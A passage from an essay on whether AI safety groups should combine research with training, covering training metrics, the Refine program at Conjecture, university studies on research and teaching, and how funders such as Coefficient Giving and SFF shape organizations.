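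Separating research and training into different organizations wouldn't necessarily help, because status comes from the whole field as well as from an employer. Training is the main activity at MATS, but a research manager there may still meet people at a conference who are more impressed by a paper than by training work. The hiring problems also affect both combined organizations like IAPS, which does research and runs a fellowship, and specialized ones like MATS, which only trains people.

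### When trainers count participants

Dedicated training organizations also have metrics to improve, such as the number of applications, participants and alumni with safety jobs. They can increase all of these without teaching anyone very much.

A training program can raise its count of alumni in safety jobs by admitting people who were going to enter the field anyway. BlueDot's count is about ten times 80,000 Hours' rough guess at how many careers BlueDot's courses added. A program that wanted to raise the count would look for applicants who already had job offers or were close to getting them. To change more careers, it might choose people who were still undecided, though more of them would end up doing something else.

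Application numbers can be misleading too. Kidd reports that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers deployed grew only 1.25-fold. MATS would have looked far more successful if he had reported only the application figures.

A career change can also turn out badly after the program has counted it as a success. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a person who helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to help OpenAI make AI more capable. A survey on the last day would have recorded this participant as one of the workshop's clearest successes. The recruiter still guessed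 that the workshops had done more good than harm, but warned that trainers often know little about the people whose careers they change.

Kidd and another commenter disagreed about whether MATS's fellows were getting better. Kidd pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had improved. The other commenter thought the typical fellow had become worse, and claimed that half of them could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. This commenter saw the falling acceptance rate as a warning, because more competition gives applicants more reason to work on whatever MATS measures. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it.

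A participant in both the fourth and eighth MATS programs took a position between Kidd and his critic, guessing that quality had gone down slightly. This person had met fewer very impressive people in the later program, but also fewer very weak ones. A few fellows in the later group seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Kidd and his critic could both be partly right, since better programmers may on average care less about safety. A coding test wouldn't detect that, and neither would counting safety jobs without looking at what people did in them.

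Participants' ratings can also distort training. Holmes writes that too much support and too little criticism early in a project can leave a fellow running uninformative experiments, and admits that challenging fellows takes a conscious effort. A manager whose promotion depended on fellows' satisfaction would find it even harder to challenge them.

Mentors could provide a better measure. People whom MATS interviewed suggested that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation to help with hiring, covering qualities such as judgment about what to research, speed and independence. If mentors filled in the same form near the start and at the end of a fellowship, comparing the two would also give some idea of what fellows had learned, although mentors might be generous to people they had trained.

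## Comparative advantage and who should train researchers

Even if a group could measure training well and rewarded it fairly, its director would still have to decide who should do it. The best teachers may also be the researchers whose work the field most needs, and teaching would take time away from that work.

Suppose that in a week, a researcher at a research group can either produce one unit of research or train four people, while a trainer at a training organization can either produce a tenth of a unit or train two people. The researcher is better at both jobs, but gives up a quarter of a unit of research for each person trained. The trainer gives up only a twentieth.

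The researcher can train four people in one week and give up one unit of research. The trainer needs two weeks to train the same four people but gives up only 0.2 units, so the field keeps 0.8 units more research if the trainer does the work. The trainer has a comparative advantage in training because the trainer's opportunity cost (what a person gives up by not doing something else) is lower.

This assumes that both produce equally good trainees. Suppose instead that each of the researcher's trainees is worth five of the trainer's. The four people the researcher trains in a week are then worth twenty of the trainer's. To train twenty people, the trainer would need ten weeks and would give up one unit of research, the same amount the researcher gives up in one week. If the researcher's trainees are worth more than five times as much, the researcher should do the training.

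The factor of five applies when the field wants a fixed amount of training. How much it should want depends on what a trained person is worth. If the trainees are equally good, there are three possibilities:

| Worth of one trainee, in units of research | What the researcher should do | What the trainer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | Research | Research |
| Between 0.05 and 0.25 | Research | Train |
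| More than 0.25 | Train | Train |

Asya Bergal, the grantmaker who thinks many researchers would do more good in field-building, in effect believes the field is in the bottom row, where the researcher should train people even though the trainer would give up less research per trainee. Training can also become the researcher's better choice if the researcher produces better trainees. If an ordinary trainee is worth 0.1 units of research, the researcher should switch to training once their own trainees are worth more than 2.5 times as much.

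The numbers are invented, and they describe two people rather than two organizations. A research group could hire the trainer and keep its researchers on research, and just as much research would get done. The example favors one arrangement over the other only if sharing an employer changes something about the two people's work.

### What research and training can share

Economies of scope are savings or improvements that come from producing two things together. If *C*(*r*, *t*) is the cost of producing *r* units of research and *t* trained people, they exist when

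*C*(*r*, *t*) < *C*(*r*, 0) + *C*(0, *t*).

The most important source of savings is probably trainees who help with the research. Suppose the researcher's four trainees contribute 0.8 units to the researcher's own project while they learn. The week of training then reduces research output by 0.2 units instead of one, or 0.05 per trainee, the same as at the training organization. If they contribute more, the researcher gives up less research per trainee than the training organization does. These savings depend on how advanced the trainees are, because someone still learning to train a neural network will contribute nothing and may slow the project down.

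University teachers seem to save some time this way. *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (Hattie and Marsh, 2004) describes a study in which Colbeck observed 12 academics at two universities. On average, they spent 19 percent of their time on activities that served both research and teaching. Whether an activity served both depended less on the students' level than on whether the academic was teaching a class or training someone to do research. Academics who treated students as apprentices combined the two more often than those who acted as counselors. Twelve people are too few to give the 19 percent much weight, but the difference between classes and apprenticeships is what we would expect from the example.

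Researchers can benefit in this way without working for the training organization. When someone at Redwood supervises a MATS fellow, the fellow's experiments help Redwood, although MATS runs the program. The case for a combined organization therefore depends on advantages that two cooperating organizations couldn't get, such as being able to move staff between research and training as needs change. Conjecture hoped for something like this when it set up its own program.

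### Refine

Adam Shimi designed and ran Refine at Conjecture in 2022 to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. He explained his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach to aligning AI looked sufficient, and that important discoveries often come from many people attacking a problem from different angles. He wanted more people to do conceptual research, theoretical work on what the problem is and what a solution would look like. But newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and adopted their way of seeing the problem, while those who worked alone got almost no feedback.

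For this reason, Refine did not match participants with specialists. Shimi served as a "generalist mentor," who would criticize any approach without steering people toward an established one. This would also take less time from conceptual researchers, who were scarce, so his argument was partly about comparative advantage. He also saw a benefit in running the program at Conjecture, where he led a team that studied how science makes progress and what that implies for alignment. He thought people who did such research would make good generalist mentors, so the team and the program would help each other.

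Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Of the five participants, two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed their assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and either developed each idea further or wrote it up and moved on.

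In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the program 0 out of 5 on its original target. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

By the usual measures of a training program, Refine had gone well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Every participant said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply, but some participants had worked on it before, and other feedback was negative. If Shimi had published only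 the exit survey, readers would have thought Refine was a success.

He blamed much of the failure on how he had run it. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants resembled each other, and he had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have put more weight on whether applicants could come up with their own ideas, learn from mistakes and put up with the insecurity of independent research. During the program, he had mostly discussed two of his own concepts and given feedback. He now thought participants should have started by quickly surveying existing research and practicing how to find holes in it.

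A dedicated training organization could have made all these mistakes. Shimi believed every program he knew of recruited too narrowly. Even PIBBSS, a fellowship that assembled a more varied group, struggled to attract social scientists. A full-time organizer might have prepared a better curriculum than someone who also led a research team, but Shimi didn't say he had lacked the time.

He had also come to doubt the goal of creating researchers who would find new approaches, because it left the hardest questions to the next generation. He thought this made sense if advanced AI was far off or if he had no ideas of his own, but he did have a plan. Separating Refine from Conjecture wouldn't have made this a better goal.

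Shimi gave three reasons for not running a second cohort: aiming properly at the target would take more effort, MATS was already doing a great job, and his own team's research was "far more fundamental and neglected than field-building."

The extra effort would have been the same for any organization. The existence of MATS is a more puzzling reason. Four months earlier, Shimi had argued that Refine was needed partly because MATS trained people for established agendas. A reader commenting on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* pointed out that MATS matched every trainee with a mentor and didn't emphasize new agendas. Shimi answered that when he conceived of Refine, there had been almost nothing people outside America could attend in person, and that other programs had since filled this gap. He had also shared some of his ideas with the organizers of MATS. But he didn't expect MATS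 to reach people with very different backgrounds, and he thought this part of Refine was the most likely to be lost. So when training is left to a specialist, the field can lose whatever the specialist doesn't do.

Only the third reason, the value of his research, is directly about combining research and training. Shimi thought he was doing a worse job than nearly every field-builder he knew while neglecting research that nobody else was pursuing. In the terms of the example, his trainees were no better than those of MATS, and training them displaced much more research. The director of a dedicated training organization would be less likely to face this choice.

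The argument depends on Shimi's estimate of the value of his own research, and a researcher is not the most impartial judge of that. Conjecture wrote in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), published the day before, that his team's work had so far mostly pointed at the hard problem without making progress on it. The company judged most of its other research just as harshly. If Shimi's research was worth less than he hoped in 2022, he also gave up less for Refine than he thought.

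Conjecture could in principle have kept Refine and found someone else to run it. But the generalist mentor had to be someone like Shimi, and Conjecture wanted those people for research. The overlap in skills that had made it attractive to combine research and training also meant that the program took time away from research. Conjecture called its hosting of ARENA and MATS's London program a "bright spot." That hosting used operations staff, whose time was less useful for research.

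### Research ability and classroom teaching

AI safety programs have published little evidence on whether researchers train people better than non-researchers do. Universities have long employed people to do both research and teaching, and there are many more studies of how well that works.

Hattie and Marsh (1996), in *The relationship between research and teaching*, combined 58 studies containing 498 correlations between the quality of academics' research and the quality of their teaching. The average correlation was 0.06, which means that either one predicted less than 1 percent of the variation in the other. The type of university and the subject made no difference. In a further study of 182 academics at one university, they found a correlation of 0.03 between the number of publications and students' ratings. The correlation was close to zero even for academics who believed that research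 improved their teaching.

In their later paper, Hattie and Marsh complained that people kept using this result to argue for funding research and teaching separately. A negative correlation might support that, but a correlation of zero means that good researchers are as likely as poor ones to be good teachers, so a combined organization could look for people who are good at both. Hattie and Marsh also noted that they had compared individuals and departments, never whole universities. They quote Astin, who studied more than 200 American institutions in 1993 and found that students were less satisfied, and did worse on most measures of development, at institutions with more research-oriented faculty. This comparison is closer to the question of whether one organization should do both, but research-oriented colleges may differ from others in many ways, such as class size.

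In the example, the researcher should do the training only if their trainees would be much better than someone else's would be. A correlation near zero suggests that in ordinary courses the trainees would be about as good. However, Hattie and Marsh mostly compared stronger researchers with weaker ones, so their data can't show how well someone who had never done research would teach.

*Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?* (Figlio, Schapiro and Soter, 2015) came closer to comparing researchers with specialized teachers. It used records from eight cohorts of first-year students at Northwestern University. Tenured or tenure-track professors taught some first-term courses, and contract instructors, most of whom worked there full time for years, taught others. Since good students might choose certain teachers, the economists compared each student's results across courses and accounted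 for which class the student took next. On average, students learned more from the contract instructors.

*Measuring Teaching Quality in Higher Education* (Conversable Economist, 2021), a blog post about later work by Figlio and Schapiro, attributes the gap mainly to a group of tenured professors who taught first-year students terribly. A contract instructor who taught that badly would probably lose the job. The contract instructors' advantage may therefore come more from the university's freedom to replace them than from their not doing research. An AI safety group can get much the same benefit by not asking its worst teachers to teach. Northwestern employed both kinds of teacher, so the study supports separating the two jobs within an organization but doesn't show that they belong in separate organizations.

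Beginners may not need an experienced teacher. Feld (2017) suggests that students who work as instructors could make up for knowing less by having more in common with the people they teach. Universities can also hire them cheaply and replace them easily, often with people who have taken the course. A training organization could likewise hire its graduates to teach, and the field would lose much less research than if a senior researcher spent the same time teaching.

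### Supervising research

The results are different for more advanced students. *Are good researchers also good teachers?* (Palali, van Elk and colleagues, 2017) studied the business and economics school at Maastricht University, which assigns students at random to tutorial groups of up to 16. All the groups in a course take the same exam, and the tutors share the marking, so a generous tutor can't give their own group higher grades. Master's students whose tutor had published in a top-level journal in the previous four years scored about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale. A tutor's total number of publications made no difference, and neither measure had a clear effect on bachelor's students' grades.

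The students didn't seem to notice. Master's students didn't rate the stronger researchers any higher, and bachelor's students tended to rate published teachers lower. An AI safety program that relied on exit surveys could easily miss the benefit of having good researchers as teachers.

The study covered only 83 teachers and left out doctoral students who taught, so it again provides little evidence about teachers who do no research. Palali and colleagues warn that it can't settle whether universities should separate research from teaching. But they found a similar pattern in earlier work by Arnold at a university in Rotterdam, where students rated better researchers lower in first- and second-year courses and higher in third-year and master's courses. They also describe a study at Bocconi University in Italy, where students were likely to learn less from professors who had stronger research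 records by one measure. The relationship reversed under another measure but was too weak to be reliable.

The best evidence on how much a department's professors matter to its doctoral students comes from Nazi Germany. In 1933 and 1934, the government dismissed about 18 percent of the country's mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses these dismissals to measure the professors' effect on students. That effect is usually hard to measure because the best students go to the best departments, but the government chose whom to dismiss for reasons unrelated to how good the students were.

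Waldinger measured each department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932. He followed the careers of 690 people who got doctorates between 1923 and 1938, comparing departments before and after the dismissals. An increase of one standard deviation in quality (a typical difference between departments) made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 citations over the student's career, compared with an average of about 11. Waldinger told Times Higher Education (*A lesson from history*, 2010) that students of highly cited professors had suffered most, and that having fewer professors per student didn't explain the damage.

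These effects are large but smaller than the example requires. An increase from 11 citations to about 17 makes the average student about 1.6 times as successful, while the example requires a factor of five. Even the raw gap between students from the ten best departments and the rest, 16.6 citations against 5.5, is only threefold, and that is partly because stronger students went to the best departments. However, citations are only a rough measure of a researcher's value. Waldinger also compared eminent mathematicians with other mathematicians, and the gap would probably have been much larger if the alternative had been a supervisor who did no mathematics.

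Some of the benefit may also have come from connections. A famous professor can recommend a student to journals and hiring committees, which helps the student's career without making the student better at mathematics. Waldinger's companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, is consistent with this. The quality of nearby colleagues mattered a lot to doctoral students but didn't affect how much professors produced, perhaps because professors already had contacts elsewhere.

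A program that picks mentors by their papers alone will miss some good ones, because eminence isn't the only thing that makes a good supervisor. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) studied advisors in a leading graduate physics program and estimated that a professor one standard deviation better at advising raised the growth in a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. The study measured advising quality by students' outcomes, so it shows that the choice of advisor matters, not that the best physicist is the best advisor.

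### From universities to AI safety programs

If these results apply to AI safety, people who specialize in teaching can run introductory courses, while strong researchers should supervise trainees' projects. The field already works roughly like this. ARENA teaches a set curriculum with its own small staff, and MATS relies on researchers to mentor its fellows.

The comparison with introductory courses is imperfect, however, because ARENA's participants have passed a coding test and chosen to spend five weeks on a specialized subject. They resemble Maastricht's master's students more than Northwestern's first-year students, so a good researcher might teach them better than the results for beginners suggest. ARENA's talks by working researchers provide some of this benefit, and an hour-long talk to 27 people takes very little research time per participant.

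Doctoral supervision differs from a fellowship mainly in length. The doctoral students Waldinger studied typically worked on their dissertations for about three years, while a MATS fellowship lasts ten to twelve weeks unless the fellow gets an extension. A mentor therefore has less time to influence a fellow, and the fellow has less time to produce research that is useful to the mentor. The benefit of an eminent mentor and the economies of scope are both likely to be smaller in a fellowship, and should grow if the fellow stays longer.

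The university studies are more helpful on who should teach than on who should run the program. A doctoral student and supervisor normally belong to the same university, so Waldinger couldn't test whether students would do as well if a separate organization handled admissions and funding. If contact with a good researcher is what matters, MATS can provide it as well as a research group can, as long as it can persuade good researchers to volunteer. If students also learn from everyone else in the department, a fellow who works in the research group's office has an advantage over one who sees a mentor once a week.

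Refine's participants were at the stage where Waldinger's students gained most from eminent supervisors, but Shimi deliberately ran Refine without such supervisors so that participants wouldn't copy them. Waldinger's results can't show whether his students became less original, because he counted citations and professorships, which may reward people for extending their supervisors' work. Refine's participants didn't develop radically different agendas even without specialist mentors, but a trial of five people over three months is too small to show whether others would.

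## What funders prefer and how grants shape organizations

Conjecture gave Refine an office and Adam Shimi's time, but the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. A few funders pay for most nonprofit work on AI safety. If they fund research and training separately, a group that does both has to present them as two separate projects, and may eventually find it easier to split into two organizations.

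### How the funders divide their money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post, one of its grantmakers expected it to give about $1 billion to AI work that year from Good Ventures, its main partner. Its three main AI teams handle technical safety, governance and capacity building (its term for field-building). The capacity-building team had 11 staff in early 2026, about a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

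Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications for training programs, events, local groups, media and shared offices. The team running the call is unlikely to fund an academic lab's general research, though it may fund a fellowship or workshop that the lab hosts. It prefers applicants to use another team's call if that call also covers their project, and it sometimes passes applications on to colleagues.

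The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team listed 21 research areas and didn't offer grants for training. A technical group that does both research and training would therefore normally deal with two of the funder's teams. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, however, covered both, and a training program could stand alone or belong to a larger organization.

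| Team | What its call covered | First step for applicants | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety (closed in 2025) | Research projects, general support for research nonprofits | A 300-word summary | $50,000 to $5 million |
| AI governance (closed in January 2026) | Research, training, general support | A form meant to take an hour at most | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant |
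| Capacity building (still open) | Training, events, groups, media, shared offices | A form about the applicant, the organization and the planned activities | From small grants to individuals up to multi-year grants |

The governance team judged first applications mainly on the plan for reducing risk, the applicant's past work and their strategic judgment. The technical team asked promising applicants for more detail on their research plans, organization, timeline and budget.

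The teams' work overlaps in places. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists a program officer from the technical team, which funds research, who mentors MATS fellows in grantmaking. The capacity-building team funds MATS.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't separate research from training. It advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its main round has a general track and two smaller ones, for projects that use AI to protect freedom or to help people with little power. Separate rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Applicants must be a charity, a company or a project with a charitable host. A large organization can submit several applications if each comes from a distinct project with its own plan, so a combined organization could apply for funding for its fellowship separately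 from its research.

The LTFF also used one fund for everything. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants, averaging a little over $40,000. Its managers announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). They had made grants part-time while mostly doing research or running organizations, because they thought full-time grantmakers rarely get to know any area deeply. One reason they gave for stopping was that they had more valuable things to do, much the same reason Shimi gave for ending Refine. They also noted that other funders now run large programs for research, career changes and field-building.

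The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, again covers technical research, governance and field-building in one fund, and now has full-time staff (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). It usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000, and existing organizations can apply for new projects (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). Donors can't assume it will be as good as the old fund. Giving What We Can, a charity evaluator, declined to apply its assessment of the LTFF to the new fund because the team and scope had changed (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*).

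Most of the LTFF's remaining money, about $2.8 million, is going to existing applicants and other projects, partly through a new platform. Applicants to the platform describe their work, how they would use the money and who is involved, along with some practical details (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

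### Why a funder may prefer a dedicated organization

Suppose a donor likes a group's fellowship but thinks its research is misguided. An unrestricted gift to the group could pay for the research, because the director decides where the money goes. If the fellowship were a separate organization, the donor could support it and leave funding the research to people who believe in it.

A dedicated organization is also easier to judge. If a combined organization's fellowship graduates can't find work, it can point to its papers, and a donor has to decide how many good papers make up for a bad year of training. Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for unrestricted grants than for project grants in its governance call, partly because general support is more complicated to assess. If an organization does only one thing, a funder can give it general support and still be fairly sure what the money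 will be used for.

The same call discouraged new organizations with "broad or multifaceted objectives." It advised them to become good at one thing before gradually adding others, though it accepted that many effective organizations pursue several aims. This preference is about how to start, so it would allow a research group to add a fellowship in its fifth year. It is nearly the reverse of starting a program inside a host organization and spinning it out.

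Coefficient Giving has since moved further toward choosing projects itself. The May 2026 post describes how staff identify a gap in the field, find a founder and help start a project to fill it. In September 2026 the funder opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for new safety initiatives. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. An organization designed to fill one gap will probably do one thing, at least at first.

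Lack of time may also push funders toward dedicated organizations, because a simple purpose is easier to grasp quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised SFF on three rounds, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Habryka tells donors that they can take part in a round in two or three hours if they already trust an evaluator, but should allow about 50 hours to choose projects themselves. Neither, however, reports preferring dedicated organizations.

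Some money is available only for research. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners have £27 million for alignment research, which supports about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The foundation Schmidt Sciences offered grants that could reach $5 million or more for technical research in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. An organization that combines research with training and outreach can apply for this kind of money, but can't use it to run a bootcamp.

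### What one trainee costs

Suppose a group spends $3 million on research, $1 million on training, and $1 million on shared expenses such as the director, accountants and office. Ten trainees enter the field that year. The cost per trainee depends on how much of the shared $1 million the group charges to training.

| Training's part of the shared cost | Total cost of training | Cost per trainee |
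|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $100,000 |
| A quarter | $1.25 million | $125,000 |
| All of it | $2 million | $200,000 |

The quarter is training's share of the $4 million that the group spends directly on research and training. Accountants often divide shared costs this way, but this is only a convention. If a dedicated program could provide the same training for $130,000 a person, it would look worse than the combined group in the first two rows and better in the last.

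A funder deciding whether the group should keep its fellowship needs to know how much the group would save by closing it. If shared costs would fall to $800,000 without the fellowship, then the fellowship costs $1.2 million, or $120,000 per trainee. If it became independent and spent $400,000 on its own director, accounts and office, it would cost $140,000 per trainee. The two organizations would together spend $1.2 million on overhead, $200,000 more than the combined one.

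So the combined group is slightly cheaper than the $130,000 program, if the research would continue either way. But a funder can't find the $120,000 in the accounts, because it depends on what the group would spend without the fellowship. The group may not know the figure either, and has a reason to guess low.

At a dedicated training organization, the funder can divide total spending by the number of trainees. This is an advantage, but the resulting figure leaves out the time of volunteer mentors like those at MATS and doesn't show how many trainees would have entered the field anyway. If five of the ten would have, every figure in the table doubles, which matters as much as whether none or all of the shared costs are charged to training.

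Shared costs also cause problems when different funders pay for research and training. If each funder pays only the direct costs of its own program, the group is short by the $1 million in shared costs. If the research funder also covers three-quarters of the shared costs and the training funder covers none, the group is still $250,000 short. A dishonest group could charge the full $1 million to each funder. To prevent this, each funder has to see the whole budget, including the part it chose not to fund.

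### Fewer grants and more sources of income

Separate organizations take more work to fund because funders have to check two sets of leaders, two budgets and two plans. This matters because grantmakers are scarce. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new recruit at Coefficient Giving would probably handle more than $30 million in the first year, and the staff don't have time to reconsider every grantee's needs every few months. Making a single large grant to a combined organization whose leaders they already trust would save them some time.

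Combining research with training and outreach saves less if the funder has separate teams for them. For example, FAR.AI's events get their own grants from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. Coefficient Giving lists a 2023 FAR.AI workshop as an example of what that team supports.

A combined organization can also raise money from people who care about only one of its functions. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others as sources of the $30 million in commitments that FAR.AI announced for 2025. If one source of funding ends, another can help keep the shared staff employed while the organization looks for a replacement. But the remaining function must then cover more of the overhead. In the example above, a fellowship that was paying $250,000 toward shared costs would need to find $400,000 if the research closed.

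Having several funders also protects an organization less than it seems to if they all made their money in the same way. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, both have a lot invested in AI. When Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, one person replied that they would have guessed more than 10 percent. A fall like that could reduce the money for research and training at the same time.

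### Restricted grants

A restricted grant is money that an organization may spend only on the purpose the funder names. A donor can use one to support an organization's fellowship without supporting its research, which separates the two budgets but doesn't split the organization.

Refine worked much like this. The LTFF could fund Refine without funding the rest of Conjecture, which handled the practical arrangements. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Five established researchers had agreed to assess the work of at least some participants, so people outside Conjecture could judge Refine on its own results.

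None of this kept the program going, because Shimi preferred his own research to training, and a grant couldn't change that. Even if the LTFF had paid for a second cohort, Conjecture would have had nobody to lead it.

Restrictions on grants can also have less effect than they appear to. Suppose a group plans to spend $1 million of unrestricted donations on its fellowship, and a funder then gives it $1 million for the fellowship alone. The group can spend the grant on the fellowship and move its own $1 million to research. The fellowship is no bigger than planned, and the funder has in effect paid for research. The restriction changes what the group does only if it would otherwise have spent less than $1 million on the fellowship.

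Restricted grants can also make it easier for an organization to split later. When Constellation left Redwood, Redwood handed over a grant that it could spend only on Constellation. If the money had been unrestricted, the two would have had to negotiate how to divide it.

### Two cases in which donors' preferences mattered

In 2016 CFAR, a rationality training organization, announced that it would focus on AI safety. In response, one donor stopped making their "modest" donations. They had already been holding back because they suspected that CFAR favored some causes over others, and they promised to give more than before to a rationality organization that favored none. Another commenter thought that teaching people to think clearly and training AI researchers were both worthwhile but would work better separately. A third commenter expected CFAR to help anyone who wanted to start a neutral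 organization.

The donor wanted an organization with a different purpose and didn't object to combining functions. CFAR had become more focused, but on something the donor didn't want to pay for. For a similar reason, Larks expected to give more to MIRI after it sold the Singularity Summit, since the sale brought MIRI closer to what Larks cared about. Both were individuals commenting online, and their reactions may not be representative of funders who give away millions.

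Apart Research is a more useful case because it involved much more money. Apart runs research competitions called hackathons, helps promising participants turn their projects into papers, and does its own research. In 2025 it warned that its work would lose momentum that June without immediate funding. It was trying to raise $954,800, enough to employ eight people for about a year.

In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a small donor asked how the shortage had happened. The donor had given about $300 because Apart's hackathons brought new people into AI safety. Apart's published budget listed $691,200 for staff, $156,000 for program costs and $107,600 for indirect costs. It didn't divide the staff costs between research and training, so a donor who cared only about hackathons couldn't tell how much of a gift would go toward them.

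In its reply, Apart mostly blamed other things. The LTFF had rated its application highly but turned it down because the request was large and the LTFF was short of money. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped and had engaged with it only to a limited extent. Apart had also expanded, assuming its income would keep rising as in earlier years.

But Apart's mix of functions did affect its funding. It had enough restricted money for particular research projects but lacked money for finding and training people around the world, for which it depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. It couldn't use one kind of money to replace the other. Apart also thought that groups with a single technical agenda could raise money more easily. It complained that people saw it as a hackathon organizer or a program for undergraduates, when most of its staff time went into its lab and its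 support for new researchers.

Apart wrote this account while it was asking for donations. A dedicated training organization that relied on the same three funders could have run out of money just as easily, and might have had no research grants to fall back on. The case is better evidence that field-building had too few funders in 2025 than that combining functions puts donors off.

Apart reorganized, survived, and kept both functions. One of its leaders started Seldon, an AI security company that Apart described as a for-profit sister organization with a distinct scope. By November 2025, according to *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*, more than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart's hackathons, and its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications.

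### What funders say and what they fund

Coefficient Giving funds combined organizations, though its advice to new organizations might suggest that it avoids them. It funds FAR.AI as well as MATS, and it supported Redwood while Redwood still had its shared office and bootcamps. It has also recommended Forethought, a research group, to other donors. In *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to last until June 2027, mainly to hire researchers but partly for fellowships and events.

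These examples show that the funder is willing to support both kinds of organization, but not whether it prefers one, because a list of grants leaves out rejected applications. Testing for a preference would require comparing approval rates for combined and specialized applicants of similar quality.

In 2023, the funder's own evidence gave it little reason to favor dedicated programs. It asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Seven named one of Redwood's bootcamps and six named MATS, which was still new. Both numbers are small. University groups were named 82 times and 80,000 Hours 66 times.

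When AI safety organizations depend on the same funder, their success is weak evidence that their structure works. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. MATS depends on the same funder for nearly all its donations. If MATS grows faster than a combined organization's fellowship, the reason may be that specialization works, or that the same few grantmakers think more highly of its leaders. And if a combined organization drops its training after losing a grant, its director may still have wanted to run both.

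Organizations that want to depend less on their current funders have trouble finding other donors because less money is available elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to help by offering some applicants matching pledges, promising, for example, two dollars for every dollar they raise from outside donors, up to a limit.

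## MIRI and CFAR from 2012 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund made one of these matching pledges, worth $1.6 million, to MIRI for a fundraiser in December 2025. By then MIRI was mainly trying to persuade the world to stop building superintelligent AI. Ten years earlier it had been a research group that did little public outreach. Before that, as the Singularity Institute, it had combined research with a conference, training in clear thinking and a lot of public writing.

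### Why the Singularity Institute taught rationality

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky realized that such an AI wouldn't automatically have good values, and the institute turned to that problem, now called alignment.

From about 2006 to 2012, however, the institute put most of its effort into building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, which led to the site LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, wrote in a comment on JoshuaFox's history that writing about AI had attracted some capable people, but too few, so Yudkowsky set out to teach people to think well first. Once he had enough readers who could follow his argument, the institute "started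 pushing on AI again."

On this account, rationality training was a way of recruiting for the AI work, and by 2012 it had largely succeeded, which made it easier for the institute to give up. CFAR, which Anna Salamon co-founded at Yudkowsky's suggestion, took over the training. The institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, ending years of confusion between the two similarly named Bay Area organizations. Nobody took over the institute's general publicity. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut back its public outreach between 2013 and 2015 to concentrate on mathematical research.

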